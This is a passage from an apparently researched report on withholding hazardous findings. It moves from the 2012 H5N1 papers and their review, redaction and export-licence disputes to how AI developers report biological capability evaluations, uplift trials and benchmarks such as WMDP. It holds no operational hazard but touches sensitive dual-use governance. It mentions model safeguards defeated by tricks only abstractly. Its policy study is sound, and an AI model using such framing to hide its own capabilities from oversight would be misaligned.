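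Karen Gerbrands, a member of the Dutch parliament, complained that virologists, including the Rotterdam researchers, dominated the panel and that it had few or no security experts. The health minister, Edith Schippers, replied that the meeting had been about the work's value to public health, and that specialists in biosecurity and weapons proliferation should examine the papers before anyone decided whether to publish them. The US health department stood by its December advice for the time being.

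### The second review

The authors had presented unpublished data and clarifications in Geneva, so NIH asked them for revised manuscripts and called the NSABB back on March 29 and 30. By then the White House had issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern. Board members questioned the authors, heard from flu specialists, journal editors and security experts, and received a classified briefing. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some scientific corrections.

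The members split over whether Fouchier's paper was "immediately enabling", meaning that someone could soon misuse the information as written. The majority thought it was not, while the minority, having read the same manuscript and heard the same presentations, thought it was. The majority still required that the authors not add certain information that would make the paper easier to misuse. In its November report, the board acknowledged that such assessments come down to "informed but subjective judgments".

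The board's choices had also narrowed since December. Michael Imperiale, a board member and University of Michigan microbiologist, told NPR that the government had originally led the board to expect a way of sharing the details with people who needed them. In March, officials said that legal and security obstacles made this impossible. The NPR story, *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (WRVO, 2012), says that the options now seemed to be publishing everything or nothing, and that this was one big reason the board came to favour publication.

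Another member, Ken Berns of the University of Florida, was blunter in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency would take the job. The board's official findings give different reasons, including the new data and the risk to international cooperation, and these probably did change some votes. But according to Imperiale and Berns, who were both in the room, the board gave up on redaction at least partly because the government could not carry it out.

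### Why the government could not share the details

Officials had described the intended recipients only in general terms. The December statement referred to a legitimate need, and the NSABB's November report mentioned people with "appropriate credentials and affiliations" who could use the knowledge for public health. A national flu laboratory in a country with H5N1 outbreaks would presumably have qualified, but it is harder to say whether a vaccine company, a military laboratory, or a graduate student at a university with no security staff would have. The November report left the design of any specific mechanism to later discussions among governments, publishers and scientists. The number of recipients was also uncertain, though Fouchier's estimate of up to 100 organisations suggests that the list would have been long.

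It was also unclear who would choose among applicants. The NSABB could only advise. One set of experiments took place in the Netherlands, and the other paper was going to an international journal, so no single government controlled both. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concludes that an authority "able and willing to decide on distribution did not exist". In March, officials told the board that they had not yet identified a mechanism but were still exploring the idea. In November the board reported that the choice was still between open communication and severe restriction, such as classification.

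*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* calls classification impractical for these papers because the researchers had done the work in an unclassified environment. That left export control, which turned out to work against selective sharing.

Researchers who agree to withhold results can lose their exemption from export controls, and according to WRVO this happened to both teams. They had agreed to limited distribution at the government's request, and American and Dutch controls took effect while the papers were on hold. The researchers could then no longer freely discuss the details with colleagues abroad, including the people limited distribution was supposed to serve.

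Redaction also posed a diplomatic problem. Under the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, agreed in 2011, countries share flu virus samples and expect to share in the benefits of research on them. Many H5N1 samples came from developing countries. In March, NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that withholding methods might jeopardise the agreement, and the Congressional Research Service also warned that donor countries might become less willing to share samples. Enemark raises a similar concern about the treaty banning biological weapons. Its members have promised to exchange biological knowledge for peaceful purposes as fully as possible, and a government that hid methods it considered relevant to weapons could arouse suspicion about its intentions.

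None of this made selective sharing illegal. The Dutch government had licensed disclosure to 19 people in Geneva. For the NSABB's March meeting, organisers obtained both American and Dutch licences so that international experts could read paper copies of the new manuscripts, which they had to return. Officials could evidently arrange access for a small group for a few days. Serving dozens of laboratories over several years would have required a permanent office to check applicants, obtain licences and deal with leaks, and nobody had agreed to run one. The board's majority and minority both called the need for a secure way of sharing sensitive findings critical, and the board urged the government to develop one quickly for future cases.

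### Osterholm's objections

Two weeks after the second review, a six-page letter to NIH from board member Michael Osterholm leaked to the press. Osterholm, who directed the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy at the University of Minnesota, had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. CIDRAP News, his centre's news service, covered the letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He wrote that NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials had cared more about getting the government out of a dilemma than about weighing the risks and benefits, though he did not allege a sinister motive.

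Osterholm's most specific complaint was that the experts who advised the board on whether people without great expertise or resources could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka. The board's decision would therefore affect their own work. He also said that nobody involved in front-line H5N1 surveillance had spoken, although the claimed benefits depended largely on surveillance. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, partly because it ignored the risk that irresponsible researchers would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. He expected the same dispute to return with the next manuscript because the board had settled nothing about policy. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said the letter made valid points that deserved further discussion.

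Amy Patterson, the NIH official he had written to, replied on April 25. "There was no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee," she wrote, as quoted in CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her other answers. According to Patterson, NIH had sent members the draft agenda on March 21 and found no comments from Osterholm. She said a Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance and control, and many members had told her the security briefing was thorough and helpful. On independent expertise, she said the board's own members were subject-matter experts chosen for their impartiality and had discussed the question at length.

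Patterson's reply deals fairly well with the charge that NIH fixed the result, since Osterholm had seen the agenda in advance and presented some of the missing arguments himself. It is less convincing on technical advice. The members may have been impartial, but they relied on specialists who had a stake in the outcome, and Patterson did not name a disinterested one. Outsiders could not judge the dispute over the briefing because the briefing was classified and Patterson was not allowed to discuss its contents.

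Secrecy had already damaged the board in other ways. According to *H5N1*, people who had not read the manuscripts commented on them publicly, and some leaks misrepresented the discussions. The members were sworn to confidentiality, so they could not correct the errors.

### The Dutch export licence

The US health secretary accepted the board's new advice on April 20, 2012, according to NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2. Fouchier was still waiting for permission from his own government.

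The Dutch government thought an export licence was its only means of intervening, according to slides hosted by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA, 2021). The EU regulation then in force required a licence to send listed items with both civilian and military uses outside the Union, and the list covered H5N1 and related technology. Bleker argued that publishing in *Science* would export that technology. He provisionally took the same view of Dutch and other European journals because they have readers all over the world, though he admitted that the British and German officials he had consulted did not all agree. Henk Jan Ormel, a member of parliament, remarked that by this logic a researcher would need a licence to publish in Barneveld's local newspaper.

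Fouchier told NPR that once he formally submitted the revised paper, *Science* would have a First Amendment right to publish it, so the Dutch government wanted to act before he did. Publishing without a licence was punishable by up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier maintained that he did not need a licence, but he applied under protest after the government held a closed meeting of scientists and security experts in The Hague on April 23. Bleker granted it on April 27. The European Society for Virology (2015) blamed this procedure for the gap between the publication of the two papers. Fouchier's did not appear until June 22.

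Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the requirement. The regulation exempted "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier's lawyer claimed both exemptions. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both claims, holding that exemptions from rules against weapons proliferation should be narrow. The court reasoned that the study had a practical aim and went beyond known methods, as *Science*'s interest in it suggested. It added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because that would weaken the state's duty to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

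An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled this ruling in mid-2015, but only on procedural grounds. The court saw nothing left to decide because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. In *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015), the political scientist Koos van der Bruggen notes that the appeal court did not determine whether the work was basic research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. He says the common opinion afterwards was that Dutch researchers still needed to ask for one, and that anyone who disagreed should go to court before applying. The rulings also left open how conference talks and emails would be treated. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a permanent independent commission to advise scientists on such questions, but the government rejected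 this in October 2014, saying that its own offices had enough expertise.

Enemark's main criticism is that the licensing system gave the government only two choices, to block the paper or to let everyone read it. He proposes a permit for "targeted export", with which the government would authorise a researcher to send the complete findings to a list of named people. The journal's editor could write a letter confirming the quality of the science, so that the author would get some credit without publishing. This would have suited the H5N1 papers better than either choice available in 2012. But to avoid suspicion, Enemark would also have the government give the findings to diplomats from every country in the biological weapons treaty. Information considered too dangerous to publish would then reach a very large group, including governments that some other members distrust.

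### The arguments for redaction and for publication

Supporters of redaction worried mainly about people who could follow instructions but could not have done the original research. David Franz, a board member, said he did not want to give "amateurs -or terrorists" information that might let them cause great harm. Fouchier and two colleagues answered that such people did not need the paper, since methods for making similar viruses were already widely published. Enemark finds this answer incomplete because a scientific paper also collects scattered information and explains it clearly, which can greatly reduce the time and skill a reader needs.

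The six dissenters on the board also doubted the promised benefits. They thought surveillance systems could not detect a dangerous strain in time for the findings to help, and that too much attention to laboratory results might distract from what was happening in nature. Keim had earlier said he was not at all confident about surveillance, and that the available vaccines and drugs were not good enough to stop a pandemic. If the benefits were years away, withholding the details in the meantime would do little harm. Imperiale has argued that when the risks are this uncertain, researchers who want to publish should have to make a convincing case that the risks are insignificant.

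Supporters of full publication thought the details were the useful part. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports Fouchier's view that affected countries had to know what to look for, so that if they found it they could stamp out the outbreak aggressively. If that failed, he said, scientists could have tested vaccines and drugs beforehand. He accepted that bioterrorism was possible but thought terrorists had far easier options. The board's majority agreed that the findings might improve surveillance, and feared that the United States would seem to be withholding health information from the places most at risk.

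Some also doubted that an attacker could gain much from reading a paper. Enemark cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that success in weapons programmes depends heavily on organisation and management, which do not transfer easily between places. This weakens the case for redaction but does not refute it, because a paper could still help a group that already had a capable laboratory.

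*Nature* eventually rejected redaction. After an independent assessment it had commissioned favoured full publication, its editors decided that in future they would not consider removing key details from a paper or limiting access to selected readers. Laboratories in many countries wanted to use the research these editors were responsible for. Neither side of the dispute could measure the risks or the benefits, and the choice depended a good deal on how one weighed an unlikely catastrophe against an uncertain public health benefit.

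### Planning restricted sharing today

No redacted version of the H5N1 papers appeared, so the case does not prove that redaction fails, although it is sometimes taken as proof. It cannot show whether an attacker would have found the missing details elsewhere, or how much the omission would have slowed legitimate research. The attempt to redact also began very late. The board was dealing with finished papers whose main result Fouchier had already announced at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the government had to invent a distribution system while two journals waited.

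A developer with a hazardous set of test questions has an easier task, because no journal is waiting to publish them and far fewer people have a legitimate need to read them. Countries that supply virus samples also have no obvious claim to the material. The strongest arguments for publishing the flu papers, which concerned surveillance and international fairness, are therefore much weaker for an answer key. They still apply if a test reveals something health authorities need to act on.

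Before a developer tells the public that qualified people can see the withheld evidence, it should have answers to the questions left open in 2012. It needs criteria for choosing recipients, someone with the authority and time to apply them, and advice on export law for each country involved. The Geneva arrangements, including the rule that readers return their copies, are a workable precedent for a short review by a few named people.

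Osterholm's letter suggests that a review panel should also hear from at least one technical expert with no stake in the release. If the developer selects all the experts, outsiders may distrust the panel's conclusion even when nobody meant to steer it. The panel should agree beforehand on what its members may say publicly, since the NSABB's members could not answer false reports about their own work.

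Restrictions need not be permanent. In its November report, the NSABB suggested four signs that H5N1 findings might need special handling: they could lead to substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures were inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information or skill. The board added that delaying publication until countermeasures were widely available might be enough. Delay would also suit a weakness in a model's safeguards that the developer can fix.

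The mechanism the board asked for in 2012 is still partly a proposal. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, published in 2026, again recommends secure platforms that would give genuine researchers different levels of access to high-risk data and record who used it. Journals have become more willing to cooperate, though. In 2025, *Science* accepted a paper with a tiered release of its sensitive data.

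## Deciding what a biological evaluation report can say in public

An AI developer writing up its own tests has more choices than the two journals had with the flu papers. It can publish a score, send the method to a few outside experts and keep the questions to itself. Since March 2025, an industry consortium, a group of evaluation researchers and the research organisation RAND have each published a non-binding procedure for making these choices. The procedures overlap a good deal but differ greatly on how to handle the methods of an uplift study.

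### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides an evaluation into parts and assigns each part to an audience. It grew out of discussions among the Forum's member companies and experts in the field. As a precaution, it says information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

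| Tier and audience | Usual contents | Contents that can move with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: the public | Research question, scientific domain, general methods, participants' background, limitations, full methods and results for public benchmarks | Models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| Tier 2: trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Detailed methods | Complete threat models, detailed analysis, ways of enhancing the model |
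| Tier 3: those responsible for the model's safety, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Training data, private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities |

The public part is fairly general. For example, a company would state that it tested how well a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols and report the model's accuracy. It would also give one sample question with the hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, removed. Trusted experts would get the complete threat model, except for the largest threats, where the Forum would withhold most of it even from them. The developer would keep the data that made the model better at biology to itself, but could announce that it had left out a subject such as virology.

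The items in the last column depend on what the evaluators find. Suppose they discover that a model gives out dangerous information and that a simple trick defeats its safeguards. The developer would normally name the model in public, but the Forum would have it withhold the name if the findings could significantly increase biological risk. The exception is a model that is already publicly available, in which case outside security experts may be able to help. The trick would stay in Tier 3 until the developer had fixed the weakness or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed. A warning that an unnamed model has such a weakness could go to the trusted network.

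Moving items in this way leaves gaps that a regular reader can learn from. If a company names the field of biology it tested in five reports and leaves it out of the sixth, readers may suspect a worrying result.

According to the Forum, some experts want more openness in every category when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. They argue that a report contains less that could help an attacker if the evaluators looked for the capability and did not find it. They also argue that outsiders need enough detail to check this negative result, because the developer's safety case rests on it. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that a developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

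The second reason seems stronger. A company that wants to release a model has a commercial interest in finding it harmless, so a reassuring result needs more checking than an alarming one. The first reason assumes the evaluators would have found the capability if it existed, but they may not have tried hard enough. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time they use to get a model's best performance.

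The Forum puts most details of elicitation in Tier 2, among the ways of enhancing a model. It acknowledges that many experts wanted to make these details public, but says there was not enough consensus to do so. As a compromise, it suggests that a developer might publish the number of hours its staff spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of software tools. Readers could not judge from the hours alone whether the elicitation was done well.

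The Frontier Model Forum described the tiers as preliminary in March 2025. Its *Publications* list, which ran to July 31, 2026, still included them and had no newer version.

### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out to specify what a developer must report so that outsiders can judge its tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers chemical and biological benchmarks, with some preliminary advice on uplift studies in an appendix.

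The first group, threat relevance, covers the capability that a test measures, the kind of attacker it concerns, the scores that would count as strong evidence of danger or safety, and one sample question with an answer. The second, test construction and grading, covers the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or software marked the responses. Under model elicitation, the developer states which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, and how it tried to get the best performance.

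The model performance group covers the scores, their margins of error, the number of test runs and any results under different conditions. Baseline performance is a comparison, usually with human experts, and the developer should describe how many experts took part, their qualifications and their working conditions. In the last and most unusual group, results interpretation, the developer explains what it concluded and what evidence would have changed that conclusion. It also predicts how the model might improve over the next few months, and reports how long its staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed.

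A report earns a full point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting only the minimum. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies all the criteria. The score measures reporting alone, so a company could earn full marks for a bad test that it described well. The information must be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for a human comparison that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

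The standard does not require developers to publish hazardous details. In their sample question, McCaslin and colleagues redact the pathogen and the procedure but state roughly how many words are missing and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test. If a detail is too sensitive to publish in any form, the developer should give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement, called an attestation, in the report. A developer that provides an attestation loses no points for the omission.

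Attestation is clearly useful here, since publishing a full account of the elicitation might reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse the model. The third party could read the account and state publicly whether the work followed good practice.

With an attestation, readers trust someone with less at stake than the developer. They need to know what the institute examined and what it concluded, and they learn almost nothing if it states only that it received a file. Even a good attestation is one body's opinion, and one reason to publish methods is that more readers may notice mistakes the first ones missed.

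### What developers left out in 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on three leading models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, all published before STREAM. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they invited each company to dispute their assessments.

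For 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues compared, at least one company had provided at least the minimum for some test. No company had met the other seven. The researchers found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed a company's conclusion.

Some omissions affected what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no change. It used a version in which the model picks the one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the version it used but did not warn readers that an easier format might hide a difference.

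Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those human scores came from a harder version of the test, so the comparison is rough, but it gives readers a much better idea of the model's ability than comparisons with other Gemini models do.

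Epoch AI found a stranger gap in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which did not give the range of possible scores for a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Participants who had only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. Without the range, readers could not tell whether the scale went above 100% or no model could have reached the threshold.

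Anthropic had not published its marking scheme either, but it may have had a good reason, since the scheme could show an attacker what a good plan contains. An attacker would learn nothing from the range of possible scores. Omissions like the score range are why Epoch AI doubts that information hazards explain what companies leave out. In June 2025 it reviewed the biological evaluations of eight companies and found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the results from publicly described benchmarks. It could find no published biological evaluations from four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

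This evidence is from the first half of 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

### RAND's risk scores

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, developed for its own research. The paper defines the information of most concern in the same terms as the US government's 2024 definition of dual use research of concern (DURC), but applies the definition to any biosecurity project, including AI work that involves no microbes.

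The review starts with the project proposal, when the lead researcher submits a short form stating whether the work is likely to produce hazardous information, who could misuse it, how severe the harm might be and what benefits the information could bring. A researcher who expects no hazard can skip the follow-up questions on risk. Hazards are often hard to foresee in a proposal, so the team fills in a second form of 16 questions within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint. The team completes both forms again at the end of the project, before publication. The centre's leaders make the decisions, and they can convene a review board of internal and external experts to advise them.

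The second form produces two scores. For likelihood, researchers answer four questions on a scale from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"). RAND adapted this scale from the standard terms US intelligence analysts use for probability. For impact, researchers score four more questions from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), on matters such as whether anyone could detect misuse early or trace it to its source. The team averages each set of scores, adjusts the averages and finds the result on a five-by-five grid.

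The grid places the project in one of four risk groups:

- Low risk: the team proceeds with no restrictions.
- Intermediate risk: it publishes the results without hazardous information, such as methods or sensitive datasets.
- High risk: it does the research, but shares the results only with selected people who need to know them.
- Critical risk: it does not do the research.

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact, for example, is an intermediate risk.

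Atanda and colleagues warn against relying on the grid alone. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its impact, so a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening has 100 times the expected harm of the same catastrophe with a 0.01% chance, yet the grid can give both the same score. The problem is greatest for very unlikely but very severe events, which are the ones people fear most from AI and biology. For these, Atanda and colleagues suggest calculating expected harm more directly and comparing it with that of other rare disasters. Averaging can also hide one alarming answer among several reassuring ones, so the leaders need to read the researchers' written explanations as well.

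### Where the procedures conflict

The Forum thinks that the detailed methods of uplift studies should stay within trusted networks or remain private. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run such studies and came to nearly the opposite view. They recommend that evaluators disclose as much about task design as is feasible and advisable, given the hazards. They want evaluators to explain how they chose the tasks, how they recruited participants and how much training they gave them in using AI. They also want evaluators to state which models they used, whether the safeguards were on and how they dealt with cheating.

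RAND would decide study by study. A low-risk trial could appear in full, while an intermediate-risk one would appear without its hazardous methods. Leaving out the methods is close to what the NSABB recommended for the flu papers in December 2011.

The Forum and STREAM agree on many other items, including a redacted sample question, a human comparison and a frank account of the limitations. They differ over details that would help both honest readers and attackers, such as elicitation methods. STREAM calls for a public account of these details, with sample prompts where possible, or else an attestation. Members of the Forum's trusted network do not have to tell the public what they thought of them.

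Attestation may be risky if the data go to a government body. A member of RAND's expert panel warned that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even when officials share it only with those who need to know. McCaslin and colleagues mention government institutes as possible recipients, but a private evaluator might sometimes be safer, particularly in the United States, where federal agencies are subject to freedom-of-information requests.

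The best part of RAND's procedure is that it starts early. A developer that waits for the results before thinking about publication will find it hard to separate dangerous findings from embarrassing ones. McCaslin and colleagues encourage developers to register in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, which results would raise a model's risk level. A developer could register its publication plan at the same time, listing what it will disclose for each kind of result. That would also make gaps in the final report less suspicious.

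### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports far more about an uplift study than the Forum's guidance suggests. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They wanted to know whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work, which benchmarks cannot measure.

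The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected.

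Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. The staff who marked the work did not know which group each participant was in.

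The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. AI users also got further through the tasks even when they did not finish. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a higher share of the AI group completed the stage.

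After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success.

The finding of "no significant difference" is weak. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst a leading model could do.

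The table sets what they published against the two sets of guidance.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | McCaslin and colleagues on uplift studies | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Public | Public | Recruitment, education, field of study, experience with biology |
| Models and safeguards | Public unless the result makes this dangerous | Public | Model families, dates of new releases during the trial, absence of classifiers |
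| Task design | Trusted networks or private | As much as is feasible and advisable | All five tasks, with their order, pass marks and equipment |
| Cheating | No specific advice | Public | Blocking and monitoring of devices; four people in the internet group reported some use of AI |
| Detailed results | Mostly trusted networks | Public statement of what the sample size can show | Results by task and stage, statistical power, analysis code |

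Hong and colleagues followed almost all of McCaslin and colleagues' advice and went well beyond the Forum's first tier. However, they did not give a complete threat model, and their statements on data and code do not mention the participants' conversations with the models. Under RAND's scheme, only a low-risk project could publish this much about its methods.

An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, helped fund the trial, and each had a representative on the board. The board approved more disclosure than the Forum's own guidance recommends.

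This is less contradictory than it looks, because the Forum calls its recommendations general, not absolute. The materials were also harmless and the main result was fairly reassuring, and some experts want more openness in similar situations. The Forum has used case-by-case review elsewhere, too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* says that the release of a benchmark the Forum funded was "pending an information hazard review". But Hong and colleagues do not explain the board's reasoning or report whether it asked for cuts, so the next team facing this decision has little guidance beyond the outcome.

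The detailed methods are useful to a critical reader. For instance, they show that the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial ended, because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark. The researchers made the change before learning who was in which group, so it looks defensible. A reader with only the Forum's first tier might never have known about it.

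Publishing the detail may also be risky, because results by task and stage show where beginners get stuck and where AI helps them. The Forum keeps most analysis of that kind in its second tier because it could direct an attacker's attention.

### The evidence on attention hazards

Al-Qaeda's internal correspondence is direct evidence that public concern about a weapon can interest an attacker in it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes an April 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the group's leaders, told a colleague that they had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern. The two men started a weapons programme the following month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Atanda and colleagues add that the group used published research to set up a rudimentary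 laboratory, but its plans never came to fruition.

The message is a good reason to take attention hazards seriously, but it doesn't help much in deciding what a company should leave out of an evaluation report. Al-Zawahiri was reacting to general expressions of alarm, which redacting methods or test questions would not have prevented. It is also widely known now that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Companies publish policies about this risk, and newspapers cover them. Another report adds little to what the public already knows unless it shows which part of making such a weapon a particular model does well.

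Publicity can also discourage would-be attackers. A specialist interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *How can we manage infohazards in biosecurity?* argued that science-fiction stories about garage-built plagues inspire attackers far more than the reality does. The specialist said that the real work would take years, cost a lot and probably end in arrest, and that a frank account of those obstacles would put people off. On this view, publishing the trial by Hong and colleagues may be mildly reassuring, because only nine of its 153 participants completed the central tasks, working in a fully equipped laboratory with harmless materials.

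That argument works only while the obstacles are real. If a later trial found that most beginners succeeded with AI, an honest report would have the opposite effect, and the Forum would be right to want most of it kept private.

### How far specialists differ

80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, published 11 anonymous answers from experienced people in government, philanthropy, universities and companies. The answers are not a representative sample, but they show how little agreement there is.

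One of the more cautious experts would disclose information publicly only when nothing else would reach the intended audience, and would apply this rule even to some broad categories of threat. The expert pointed out that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. Another expert was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it.

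Others thought secrecy was already doing more harm than carelessness. On entering the field, one had found it surprisingly hard to learn what problem they were supposed to be solving, because people would not describe it. Another said a few people had gained a lot of influence by holding information that others could not see. In the areas where this expert could check their reasoning, the expert found too many mistakes to justify that trust. An expert also complained to 80,000 Hours that the US government withholds some of the DNA sequences it considers dangerous from the companies that screen orders for them.

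Several of the experts rejected a simple choice between secrecy and publication. One would give national security officials a detailed factual account and other biosecurity specialists a more general one, and might not mention misuse to the public at all. Another preferred to publicise weaknesses that only governments can fix, using a measured tone and including solutions, after consulting people outside the research team.

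The complaint about unchecked influence applies especially to AI companies. Epoch AI points out that developers have an incentive to underreport biological capabilities or test for them too little. A developer that also decides alone what counts as an information hazard can hide weak work by citing that hazard as the reason for withholding details, and outsiders cannot tell when this has happened.

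The case for openness is strongest for the ordinary facts that Reed and colleagues and Epoch AI found missing. The number of questions, the answer format, the range of the scale, the margin of error and the experts' scores would help nobody make a weapon. A developer should publish them by default and explain any exception. There is a stronger case for withholding complete threat models, working methods of defeating safeguards and findings about which steps a model makes easier. For these, an attestation, or publication delayed until the developer has fixed the problem, is better than silence. Even harmless test questions may need to stay private, because a test can lose its value once its questions are public.

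Uplift studies fall between these groups, and the Forum's general rule seems too strict for them. When the materials are harmless and the techniques are standard, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, publishing the methods gives an attacker little help and lets everyone else judge how far to trust the result. A study closer to real weapons work would deserve more caution.

Developers could borrow two rules that SecureBio has adopted for its own assessments of AI models. A company may identify confidential business information in a draft, but may not remove results because they are unfavourable. And whenever SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions. This takes one sentence, and readers who cannot see the evidence still learn how much the conclusions depend on it.

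## Benchmarks with a public part and a restricted part

Benchmark makers keep some test questions private because they are too hazardous to publish. They also keep questions private, even harmless ones, to prevent what researchers call contamination, which is when test questions get into a model's training data. A question then stops working as a test, because the model may recall the answer without being able to work it out.

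How a benchmark's questions are divided depends on the reason for restricting some of them. A maker worried about hazard removes the most dangerous questions and can publish the rest, while one worried about contamination keeps a held-out set of similar questions that nobody outside the team sees. Since 2024, three biological benchmarks have been divided in very different ways.

### Publishing proxy questions

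By 2024, developers and governments were testing models for dangerous knowledge, but mostly with private questions that other researchers could not use. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, 1,273 on biology and the rest on chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

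The questions are proxies because they cover subjects that lead up to dangerous knowledge, lie close to it or form one component of it, but stop short of weapons information. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model that does badly on these subjects probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too. A high score is less informative, because a model might know many separate facts but be unable to combine them into a workable plan.

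The team immediately removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped assess whether publication would comply with US export controls.

The team kept 122 of the biology questions it had removed and used them to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for them. If so, a model should do about equally well on both sets, and anything that lowered one score should lower the other. The researchers lowered the scores with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. It cut one small model's score on the public biology questions from about 64% to 31% (guessing would give 25%), and the score on the removed questions fell as well. Outsiders therefore got some benefit from the removed questions without reading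 them.

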